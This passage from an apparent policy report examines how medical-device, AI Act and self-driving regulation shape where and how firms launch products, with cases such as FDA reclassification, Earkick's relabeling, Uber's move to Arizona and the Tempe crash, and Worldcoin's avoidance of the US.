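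Grennan and Town then built a model in which longer trials reduce the chance that a doctor uses an inferior stent, but also delay new stents and discourage some companies from entering the market. In that model, the best EU policy would have required trials at least six months longer, raising the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5% to 8%. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. So the stricter system may have been about right for stents, and Europe's earlier access did its patients more harm than good. The balance could be different for devices that treat patients with no alternative.

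European doctors also relied on information from the trials that American rules required. If the FDA had matched the EU's lighter requirements to win launches back, companies would have had less reason to run large trials, and doctors in both places would have known less. Better tracking after launch could replace some of this testing. Grennan and Town estimate a gain of 19% in the extreme case where doctors learn as much from tracking as from trials and the tracking costs nothing extra.

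### When the FDA moves a device to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes lowers its requirements for an established type of device, a decision called reclassification. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) uses these decisions from 1980 to 2015 to measure how lighter rules affect innovation, competition and safety. Some moved devices such as soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, which usually replaced premarket approval with a 510(k). Others moved simpler products such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I, which usually ended review before sale.

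Rogers compared reclassified devices with similar types that the FDA left alone or reclassified later. This comparison works best if companies could not predict the timing, and apparently they could not. For example, the FDA took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses, partly because the data it needed were in confidential applications, according to an earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators* written for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference (Rogers 2023). The table gives the newer estimates, all relative to the comparison devices.

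| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patent filings and FDA submissions up 140% to 315% | Modest rise in patent filings |
| Entry by firms new to devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Entry by existing device makers | Fivefold increase | No change |
| Serious adverse events | Small rise, not statistically significant | Significant fall |

Smaller and less experienced firms increased their innovation the most, which fits Stern's finding that such firms avoid new categories. Prices for outpatient procedures that used Class I devices fell by 32% after the change. The estimate for new entry after a move to Class I was 200% in the 2023 version instead of 72%, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

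Rogers attributes the fall in adverse events mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, makers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had met the FDA's requirements. Once a device moved to Class I, its maker lost that defense and had more reason to prevent injuries. Two results support this explanation. Safety improved most among large firms, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can, and it did not change in a later round of reclassification, after makers had already lost the defense. For simple, well-understood products, the threat of liability seems to have made up for the lost review. Rogers warns that reclassifying a device while people are still discovering how it fails can increase the risk.

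Rogers found that innovation in similar devices did not fall when a device was reclassified under lighter rules. It should have fallen if heavy regulation had pushed inventors into neighboring categories with lighter rules, because reclassification would have drawn them back. Strict rules seem to have left products undeveloped instead of moving the work elsewhere, although American data cannot rule out that some of it had gone abroad.

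Reclassification mostly changes how strict the rules are, but also how clear they are. A company seeking premarket approval has to work out what trial will satisfy the FDA, while one using 510(k) has to show that its device is similar to one already on the market, which is easier and better defined. In industry estimates that Rogers cites, the average cost falls from $75 million to $24 million. Because strictness and clarity change together, these results do not show how much innovation could increase if the FDA clarified the rules for Class III devices without lowering its standards.

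### Europe tightens its rules and launches begin to shift

The EU overhauled its system after the French company PIP was found in 2010 to have filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, became mandatory on May 26, 2021, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*. It requires stronger clinical evidence and puts many products, including more software, in higher risk classes. It also left fewer notified bodies to certify devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, an evidence review by Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), reports that certification now takes a median of 19 to 22 months from application. The industry's 2012 study found that European reviews of high-risk devices took 3.4 months on average. Both figures come from industry reports and cover different mixes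 of devices, but the increase is too large to be explained entirely by the different mixes.

*Reforming medical device regulation in Europe* (Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 211 makers of devices and diagnostic tests, in which companies reported that the EU was no longer their priority for a first approval. They also reported that launches of innovative devices in the EU had fallen by 33% at large device makers and 19% at small ones, and that the US had become more attractive, especially to large companies. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and the industry was seeking changes to the law at the time.

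Approval records show a slower shift. Kadakia and colleagues traced 230 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, and companies had launched 80% of them abroad first. The number launched first in the US rose from two in 2013 to 12 in 2023, and the trend in their share of approvals was statistically significant. Where dates were available, the median time from foreign launch to FDA approval was 5.1 years. Many of the devices approved in 2023 therefore reflect launch decisions made before the new EU rules applied, so the records may not yet show the full effect. They also cannot show whether European rules caused the trend, because the FDA was introducing faster programs for innovative devices over the same years.

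The new European system is unclear as well as strict. Schönfelder and colleagues report that notified bodies reach different conclusions about similar products and have no uniform standard for clinical data. They are not allowed to advise companies on how to meet the requirements, and there is no public database of their past decisions. Their checks are also uneven. Expert panels found serious flaws in clinical evaluations that notified bodies had accepted, including studies with too few patients, yet all of those devices reached the market. Stern's results suggest that this kind of unpredictability would delay new devices even if the required evidence stayed the same.

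High-risk devices would face at least as much scrutiny in the US as in Europe, because the FDA still requires proof of effectiveness and reviews each application itself. Companies that prefer the FDA are accepting a demanding regulator whose expectations they understand better, much as Baker and Raskolnikov's theory of legal uncertainty would predict.

The evidence on software is less reassuring because many digital products face only light review in the US. Developers interviewed for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Early Feasibility Studies for Digital Health Technologies* described a "US-first, EU-second" approach. They attributed this to the FDA's specific guidance on digital health, its established process for early questions and its structured timelines for answers. Some companies had delayed or dropped innovative features in their EU products. The interviewees' reasons were more about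 clarity than leniency, although developers have little incentive to tell researchers they prefer weaker checks.

Within Europe, sales are growing fastest for the types of device with the lightest rules. Azamatov and colleagues put annual growth at about 15% to 20% for digital health and wearables, many of which make no diagnostic claim, and 4% to 8% for implants. They caution that small, new markets grow quickly in percentage terms and that the implant market is mature, so the difference does not show that regulation redirected investment.

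A better test will be possible after February 25, 2027, when a new EU regulation will start limiting how long notified bodies can spend on each stage of an assessment, up to 260 days in total, excluding a limited number of permitted interruptions. The limits will make the wait more predictable without reducing the evidence that companies must provide. From 2028, notified bodies must also publish their median times and costs every year, so researchers will not have to rely on industry surveys for these figures. If launches return to Europe under the same evidence requirements, uncertainty about timing was probably part of the problem. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision that would reduce notified bodies' involvement for some devices. Schönfelder and colleagues expect it to take effect in 2027 as well, so a recovery in launches could reflect either clearer or lighter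 rules.

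## Do firms relabel products to stay out of the regulated class?

Many of the fastest-selling digital health products in Europe make no diagnostic claim. Leaving out that claim often keeps a product out of the regulated class without the maker having to change its software or leave its home market.

### How wording decides the class

A regulator that sorts products by risk needs to know what people will use them for, and the product itself often doesn't show this. A wristband that estimates blood pressure is harmless to a curious runner but dangerous to a heart patient who adjusts medication based on its readings. Device law and the EU AI Act therefore both start from the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states. Under the AI Act, the statements that count include instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documentation, according to the law firm Freshfields' commentary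 *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

The maker writes all of these documents, so it can partly choose its product's regulatory class. A firm that stops claiming its app treats depression isn't necessarily evading regulation, because it gives up customers who want treatment, and some of them may see a doctor instead. But if people use a relabeled chatbot for the same problems as before, the risk has not changed.

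How much relabeling helps a maker stay out of the regulated class depends on what else the regulator examines, such as what the software does and how people use it. The FDA relies mostly on the maker's claims for wellness products, while the MHRA gives more weight to functions and actual use.

### The FDA's line between wellness and treatment

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised two policies that determine how much health software it reviews. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not examine a low-risk product if its maker intends it only for general wellness. Claims about stress, sleep, fitness or concentration qualify if they mention no disease. A maker may also mention a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and the link must be generally accepted in medicine.

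A firm can sell software that records sleep, work and exercise without FDA regulation if it says the software may help people live well with anxiety, but not if it claims the software helps treat an anxiety disorder.

A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that the two kinds of permitted claim have different legal bases. Software that makes no reference to disease is not a device, because Congress excluded it in 2016. Software that mentions a disease in the approved form is allowed only through the FDA's enforcement discretion, which the agency can withdraw. A maker that wants certainty therefore has a reason to leave diseases out of its marketing.

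The low-risk condition is meant to stop makers from relabeling dangerous products. For example, a wearable that estimates blood glucose with tiny needles fails the condition even if its maker markets it only for nutrition and tells diabetics not to use it. But the FDA mainly looks for physical hazards, by checking whether a product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology such as a laser that is unsafe without specific controls.

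A chatbot has none of these features, although it can give a suicidal person bad advice. The FDA could decide that generative AI is a technology that needs specific controls, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither of the January policies mentions AI. A company that markets its chatbot only for relaxation therefore has a good argument for exemption, but the FDA may not accept it.

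The guidance also seems inconsistent. In one passage, the FDA excludes products whose labeling refers to specific diseases, yet its list of acceptable claims names migraine, anxiety and type 2 diabetes. The exclusion probably applies only to the body sensors discussed just before it, but the FDA does not say so. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise warns of new questions and ambiguities that may make the policy hard to apply.

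The FDA has loosened its position on wearables that report blood pressure. In July 2025 it sent WHOOP a warning letter about a strap that gave users daily blood pressure estimates. WHOOP considered this a wellness feature, but the FDA argued that such estimates are "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label. Six months later, the revised policy included a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure as an example of a wellness product, provided that the maker has validated the readings and makes no medical claims.

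Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) predicts that this will frustrate companies that took similar products through FDA review. One of them, Aktiia, received clearance for a cuffless blood pressure monitor in the same month that WHOOP received its letter. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they are better off choosing the wellness label and disputing any objection from the FDA.

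The second policy, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers software that advises clinicians. To stay outside device law, such software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with general medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
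4. It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

A company can't meet these conditions with wording alone, because it has to show clinicians how the software reached its recommendation. It also has to sell to professionals, so a therapy chatbot for patients doesn't qualify.

The previous version of the FDA's guidance, from 2022, shows that a class boundary can change what software tells its users. The agency held that software recommending one specific treatment, rather than a set of options, failed the third condition. A maker could avoid regulation by having its software list alternatives that no sensible doctor would choose. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's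 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency also moved one of its examples, software that identifies patients in the approved group for a chemotherapy drug, out of the device category.

These revisions made the rules both clearer and less strict. If more firms sell their products as wellness aids or clinical advice after January 2026, the reason may be that the FDA now permits more.

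### How the UK regulator looks past the label

In 2025, the MHRA first published *Digital Mental Health Technology*, its guidance on mental-health software. Under this guidance, a product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as monitoring or treatment, and is aimed at a clinical condition or symptom. An app that tracks anxiety levels has a medical purpose, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not, because it isn't aimed at a condition or symptom. An app that reduces mild stress for people with epilepsy also has a medical purpose, because its users have a diagnosed condition.

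Besides clinicians' recommendations, the MHRA can count other evidence against a "well-being" label. This includes social media posts in which the maker suggests that the app reduces the risk of depression, and use by a National Health Service clinic. It also includes the app's use of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, if everyone can continue whatever their score. A maker that wants to stay outside device law must therefore remove medical hints from its advertising and make sure clinicians are not recommending the product. It could also turn away people with high scores, which would change the product itself and probably make it safer, but those people would still need help.

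The MHRA exempts software that does only simple tasks, such as passing messages to a human coach or displaying fixed lessons. The exemption covers a fixed sign-up form but not a generative chatbot that collects the same information by conversation, because the chatbot uses AI to process what users write. Makers can avoid regulation by leaving AI out, and they can certify the complex parts of an app separately from the simple ones.

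One of these exemptions applies in Great Britain, but makers seeking EU certification cannot use it. It lets a maker treat a questionnaire score as a simple calculation if user studies show that typical users can check it without a calculator. The same scoring tool may therefore be a device in France but not in Scotland.

In the worked example from the theory section, relabeling was worthwhile only if the relabeled product had less than a 12.5% chance of still falling under the rule. The MHRA raises that chance by considering how people use a product as well as what the maker claims. But this works only if the agency finds out about the use, and an app may have thousands of users with depression before the agency learns that doctors are recommending it.

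### Earkick changes its description twice

A well-known case of relabeling in AI mental health is Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda. In *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, Shastri (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the company at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist. When users began using the word in their reviews, Earkick adopted it so that the app would appear in searches. In late September 2025 it dropped the medical terms again, changing its website's description from "Your empathetic AI counselor, equipped to support your mental health journey" to "chatbot for self care".

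That August, Illinois had barred anyone from offering or advertising therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000. The law defines therapy to include services that improve a person's mental health as well as those that diagnose or treat. However, it exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy, and "self care" fits that exemption far better than "counselor" does.

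Karin Andrea Stephan, Earkick's chief executive, called the Illinois law "very muddy" and kept the app available there. The makers of Ash blocked users in the state. Earkick relabeled its product and Ash's makers withheld a similar one under the same unclear rule, as the theory predicts for firms that judge their odds differently or have different amounts to lose.

It is harder to say whether unclear law caused Earkick's change. Earkick would have had a reason to stop saying "counselor" even under a perfectly clear law, because a flat ban is the strictest rule a company with no licensed therapists can face. In Shastri's report, Stephan did not attribute the new wording to Illinois. Federal regulators were also paying attention. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, had just opened inquiries into seven chatbot companies, and the FDA had scheduled its meeting on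 AI mental-health devices.

Earkick had earlier adopted the language of therapy to attract customers, when nobody was enforcing a rule against it. A firm weighs the customers a medical claim brings against the scrutiny that comes with it. Stricter enforcement makes such claims less appealing to firms, but it may do little to change what users ask Earkick's panda chatbot for help with.

The ban also left careful developers without a way to comply. Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth College laboratory tested the therapy chatbot Therabot in a randomized trial, noted that Illinois offered no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. Under such a law, even a company with good evidence gains nothing from calling its product therapy, and companies without evidence can call their products self-care.

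### Article 6 of the AI Act, step by step

A provider, the AI Act's term for a firm that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, uses Article 6 of the Act to work out whether the system is high-risk.

1. **Product route.** The system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if that product needs assessment by an outside body.
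2. **Listed uses.** Otherwise, the provider checks whether the intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system for a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
3. **Exemption.** A system for a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, described below.
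4. **Profiling.** A system for a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict performance at work.
5. **Record.** A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, and register it in an EU database.

The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting documents into set categories or finding duplicates. The second covers improving work that a person has already finished, such as flagging contradictions in a completed report. The third covers detecting patterns in past human decisions, provided the system doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The fourth covers tasks that only prepare for a decision, such as indexing or searching files.

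Under the product route, a chatbot that stops being a medical device also leaves the high-risk class, unless it has a listed use.

The Commission proposed in November 2025 to abolish registration for exempt systems. The Council and the Parliament both wanted to keep it, and Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* (2026), written a month after negotiators agreed on the amendment, still lists it as a duty. Registration makes a claimed exemption visible to the authorities, who otherwise might not know that the system exists.

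If a national authority concludes that a supposedly exempt system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine if it does not, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended some of the leniency for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

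A provider that adopts a lenient but defensible reading of the AI Act's high-risk class risks little more than an order to comply with the stricter reading. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a small penalty for a slight breach encourages firms to take too much risk. Uncertainty about the high-risk class may also encourage firms to claim exemptions, because it makes an aggressive reading easier to defend as an honest one.

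### What the draft guidelines changed

The AI Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6, with practical examples, by February 2, 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, had said a week earlier that the guidelines had to provide legal certainty and needed more time. The Commission released a draft in May, took comments until June 23, and planned another round of consultation before adopting the guidelines. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

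Under the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If it presents a general-purpose system as suitable for a wide range of work, authorities may treat feasible and foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Adding a human reviewer does not change the class either, because high-risk systems must have human oversight. A provider also cannot avoid the class by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because authorities will assess connected parts together.

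Law firms disagree about how far this goes. Freshfields' account suggests that a provider can still limit its intended purpose if it excludes high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. Gowling WLG concludes that neither disclaimers nor narrow descriptions help if customers are realistically going to use the system for high-risk purposes. A general writing assistant could therefore fall outside the class on Freshfields' reading and inside it on Gowling's. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

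A consistent exclusion can also shift the provider's obligations to a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, against the developer's instructions, could become responsible for technical documentation and risk management of a system it did not build.

### One CV tool, two descriptions

A hypothetical company that sells software for handling job applications could describe it as a tool that ranks applicants by how well they suit a job, or as one that puts applications into a common format so recruiters can search them.

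| Question | "Ranks applicants by suitability" | "Formats applications for searching" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a listed use? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Is it only procedural or preparatory? | No, a ranking judges the candidates | Probably, if it only converts and indexes text |
| Does it profile people? | Yes, it predicts how well they would do the job | No, if it draws no conclusions about them |
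| Class | High-risk | Exempt, with written reasons and registration |

The second description is legitimate if it is true. The draft guidelines list turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task, and exempt a tool that writes job descriptions based on a recruiter's instructions. A company that removed the ranking function would lose a valuable feature, and its product would no longer judge candidates automatically.

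Suppose the company keeps the ranking function but uses the second description. The software still sorts search results by predicted suitability, and recruiters read the first twenty. Under the draft, the system remains high-risk because scoring or ranking material for a human to assess is more than a procedural task. The profiling rule leads to the same result. The company's claim that recruiters make the final decision would not change the classification.

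Other cases fall in between and are harder to classify. A recruiter who searches for "five years of Java" filters applicants as effectively as a ranking would, even though the tool only indexes text. If the software also returns people who wrote "backend developer", it has started to infer what candidates can do. The four conditions don't specify how much inference turns a search into an evaluation.

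Relabeling a CV tool would remove less outside scrutiny than relabeling a medical device. For most listed uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance before sale and doesn't need outside approval. But a provider that escapes the regulated class avoids duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and the authorities lose records that would help them investigate a complaint.

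### How common is relabeling?

Nobody has counted how many firms relabel AI products to avoid regulation. The best evidence on the AI Act comes from interviews. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, conducted 15 interviews with companies, business associations and civil society groups in September and October 2025. They also held a workshop with 15 participants.

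Some interviewees described firms that positioned their products to seem less exposed to regulation. These firms stressed distinctions that the AI Act does not explicitly recognize, and put off classifying their systems until the rules became clearer. Other interviewees said that companies limited or avoided high-risk AI, even when they lost business by doing so. Some companies were deliberately delaying compliance until enforcement authorities existed. A civil society group said the exemption from the high-risk class looked like a loophole for opting out.

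Hacker and colleagues do not report how many interviewees described each practice, and they chose participants for variety, not as a representative sample. The German AI Association, which represents companies affected by the law, supported the study. Interviewees had reason to emphasize the harm done by unclear rules, but much less reason to admit relabeling their own products. The interviews therefore show that the practice exists and that people in the industry connect it with uncertainty, but not how common the practice is.

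The software company SAP and the online bank N26 both said they were waiting for official guidance on classification. Tiplu, a medical software firm, sells a tool that drafts medical letters. It says the tool only supports documentation and is not a medical device, but it reported that tenders had started to demand that products meet every legal requirement that might apply now or in future. Such demands can reduce the benefit of placing a product in a less regulated category.

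In March 2023 appliedAI, a German organization that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the drafts of the AI Act. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The unclear cases were in areas such as employment, critical infrastructure and product safety. This suggests that many firms had room to argue for a lighter class, but appliedAI did not measure how many did so. The 40% is also a poor guide to how many systems are unclear today, because the final law differs from the drafts and the systems were not a random sample of those on the market.

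Researchers could measure relabeling more directly by comparing archived product pages and app descriptions from before and after a rule changed, and testing whether the software had changed too. Illinois's law would suit this method well because it took effect on a known date. However, app store descriptions are usually the same across the United States, so firms in other states would not make a clean comparison group.

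### Tesla's two descriptions of its driving software

Tesla's case, outside health, is better documented because its correspondence with its regulator was obtained through a public records request. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving, at least under some conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test Levels 3 to 5 on public roads to obtain a permit, train their test drivers and report crashes. Its testing rules do not cover Level 2.

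In late 2020 Tesla let selected customers try software that drove on city streets. It told the DMV that the software was Level 2 and that it expected the finished version to remain Level 2, so the permit rules did not apply. Tesla sold the package as "Full Self-Driving Capability", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly predicted that the cars would soon drive themselves.

Tesla's description to the DMV was accurate in the sense that drivers had to supervise the car. But law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman argued that a prototype should be classified at the level of automation its maker is designing toward. By that standard, Tesla's customers would have been testing an autonomous vehicle without a permit. The DMV initially accepted Tesla's classification, but in January 2022 it told the company it was reconsidering, citing videos of dangerous driving and federal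 investigations.

Tesla still faced some scrutiny. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen checks that drivers were paying attention. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using the self-driving software.

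In July 2022, meanwhile, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A state law that took effect in 2023 barred carmakers from marketing partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive and threatened a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars. By then Tesla had added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the DMV dropped the threat after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The state had made Tesla's advertising match the description that kept its software out of the permit rules.

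## Does risky activity move to places and firms with lighter supervision?

Four years before Tesla told California that its driving software needed no permit, Uber made a similar argument to the same agency and lost. In December 2016 it trucked its self-driving test cars to Arizona, which required no special permit. Fifteen months later an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there.

### Why Uber left San Francisco

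California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles date from 2014, and state law defines these as vehicles that can drive without "the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco in mid-December 2016 without applying for a permit. Its self-driving chief, Anthony Levandowski, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the cars fell outside the definition because an employee had to watch the road at all times. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit, and said the DMV had not explained the difference when Uber asked.

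The literal definition supported Uber. But almost any prototype needs a human monitor, so under Uber's reading the testing rules would have covered hardly any tests. The DMV held that a car was autonomous if the technology was built into it, whether or not someone was monitoring it.

When Uber moved its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona in 2016, it knew that the California DMV wanted it to get a permit. The two had been arguing since September, after a DMV lawyer saw a video of what looked like a self-driving Uber in San Francisco, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*. The agency said a permit could take less than 72 hours once an application was complete (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). In a letter of December 16, the California Attorney General (2016) told Uber that 20 other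 companies had obtained one. The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and trucks left with the cars the next day (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, 2016).

The permit required little. A company had to hold $5 million in insurance or a bond, report crashes, and report each time a driver had to take over from the software. Legal experts told The Drive that Uber probably wanted to avoid the takeover reports, which could reveal how well its technology worked. Uber's cars had run several red lights during the San Francisco pilot. The company blamed human error, but internal documents seen by the *New York Times* showed that the software had been driving.

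Uber accepted the permit in March 2017, becoming the 26th company to hold one, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* (2017). Neither the law nor the DMV's reading of it had changed since December, so Uber had not been waiting for clarity. The loosely worded definition gave Uber an excuse to launch without a permit, but the company left because it did not want to meet a clear requirement that the DMV enforced.

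Uber might have tested in Arizona anyway. Fortune (2016) noted that Uber already had work under way there and that its spokesman would not say whether the company had planned the move. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber during the dispute, promising "open arms and wide open roads". Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was also testing in Arizona, although it had a California permit.

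Most of the activity stayed in Arizona after the dispute ended. The California permit covered only two cars, and Uber had no immediate plans to carry passengers in them. The relocated cars were still in Arizona in March 2017, and Uber had started a passenger service in Tempe the month before, according to Fortune (2017).

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake hard because Uber had designed it not to do so when braking could no longer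 prevent a crash.

Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The employee behind the wheel had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

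The NTSB also cited insufficient oversight by Arizona's Department of Transportation as a contributing factor. A 2015 order by Ducey let companies test without applying, as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct it. The order created an oversight committee, but it met only twice, and the state collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*.

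| State | Rules for testing with a driver at the time of the crash | What the state did afterward |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permit required, with operator training, earlier testing in controlled conditions, and reports of crashes and takeovers | Kept the permit and let Uber resume in 2020 |
| Arizona | No application or permit | Suspended Uber, but had added no requirements for other companies by late 2019 |
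| Pennsylvania | No state guidance | Introduced a voluntary permit in July 2018 |

California's rules might not have prevented the crash. They required trained operators who actively monitored the car, but Uber's employee had completed three weeks of training and was supposed to be watching the road. The NTSB criticized Uber for recently cutting the number of employees per car from two to one, but California did not require two. Uber was also testing in San Francisco by then, so its California permit had not led it to fix its safety culture.

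Regular reports could have given a regulator some warning. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, although in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. But the NTSB points out that a company can reduce the number of takeovers by human drivers by letting its software keep control for longer, which may be more dangerous. The Arizona case is therefore strong evidence that testing moved to a place with less scrutiny, but weaker evidence that the move caused the death.

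After the crash, Uber moved toward closer supervision. It stopped all testing and resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two employees in each car. It first obtained Pennsylvania's new permit, which the state did not require. All six companies testing in the state had obtained one, and officials told the NTSB that companies valued it as a stamp of approval. California reinstated Uber's permit in February 2020, and the company limited testing to two cars in daylight, as Carey (2020) reported in *Uber resumes AV testing in San Francisco*.

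### Tesla's driverless cars in Texas

Tesla's taxi services now show a similar geographic pattern. By September 2026, more than 200 of its taxis were operating without a safety driver in Texas and Florida, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That month it also put dozens of cars without steering wheels or pedals on the streets of Austin. InsideEVs reported that Tesla has about 580 cars offering rides in San Francisco, all with a driver.

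California requires permits to test and operate driverless taxis, and Tesla had not applied for them, according to Aaj News' *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits*. Tesla would first have to log at least 50,000 miles of autonomous driving on the state's roads. That requirement is clear, so legal uncertainty does not explain why Tesla had not applied. The company may want to avoid the process, or its software may not yet be able to pass. Tesla is also headquartered in Austin, which would be a natural place to start under any rules.

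Waymo, the market leader, has stayed in California despite the state's rules. It has the permits Tesla lacks and operates more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 14 cities, in California as well as in more lenient states. The difference between the two companies suggests that demanding permit requirements displace only some firms, and that those least able to show their product is safe may be the most likely to go elsewhere.

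Texas, the lenient state, has also tightened its rules. Since May 2026, it has required companies to register their automated vehicles, and the first count showed 42 Tesla taxis and 577 from Waymo, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Registration is a light form of scrutiny, but it gave the public its first official figures.

### Worldcoin leaves Americans out

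Worldcoin, now called World, is a more likely case of unclear law displacing activity. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, co-founded the project to let people prove online that they are human. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and users in many countries receive crypto tokens for signing up. When Worldcoin launched in July 2023, it did not offer the tokens to people in the US, citing regulatory uncertainty there.

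The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was arguing in court that many crypto tokens were unregistered securities, but it had not written rules for determining which ones. So a company could not be sure that a new token was lawful until the SEC decided whether to sue.

Kenya became one of the project's busiest markets. About 350,000 people signed up, many of them attracted by tokens worth around $50. The Kenyan government suspended the scans on August 2, nine days after the launch. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the collection had been unlawful, partly because the payments had undermined people's consent, and ordered the company to delete the data.

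The same week, World began offering the tokens in six American cities. Congress had not changed securities law, but the new administration had abandoned much of the SEC's campaign against crypto companies. World had avoided the US while enforcement was unpredictable and entered once it eased, which suggests unclear law was a large part of why it had stayed out. But American policy had become more lenient as well as more predictable, so the timing cannot show how much each change mattered.

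It is less clear whether the project escaped scrutiny. The regulatory uncertainty in the US concerned the tokens, but the main danger to Kenyans was losing control of their biometric data. Kenya has had a general privacy law since 2019, while the US has no federal equivalent. Two months before the launch, Kenya's data protection authority told the company to stop collecting iris data, but the company continued. Spain, which has a stronger authority, temporarily banned the scans in 2024. Kenya therefore had stricter written law on biometric data than most of the US, but less capacity to enforce it quickly.

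Unlike most software, the project relied on a limited supply of devices, and an Orb scanning people in Nairobi could not be used in Chicago. Keeping the tokens out of the US may therefore have increased the number of scans elsewhere, although the company had been recruiting test users in poorer countries since 2021 and would probably have launched there anyway.

### Mortgages move to lenders outside bank regulation

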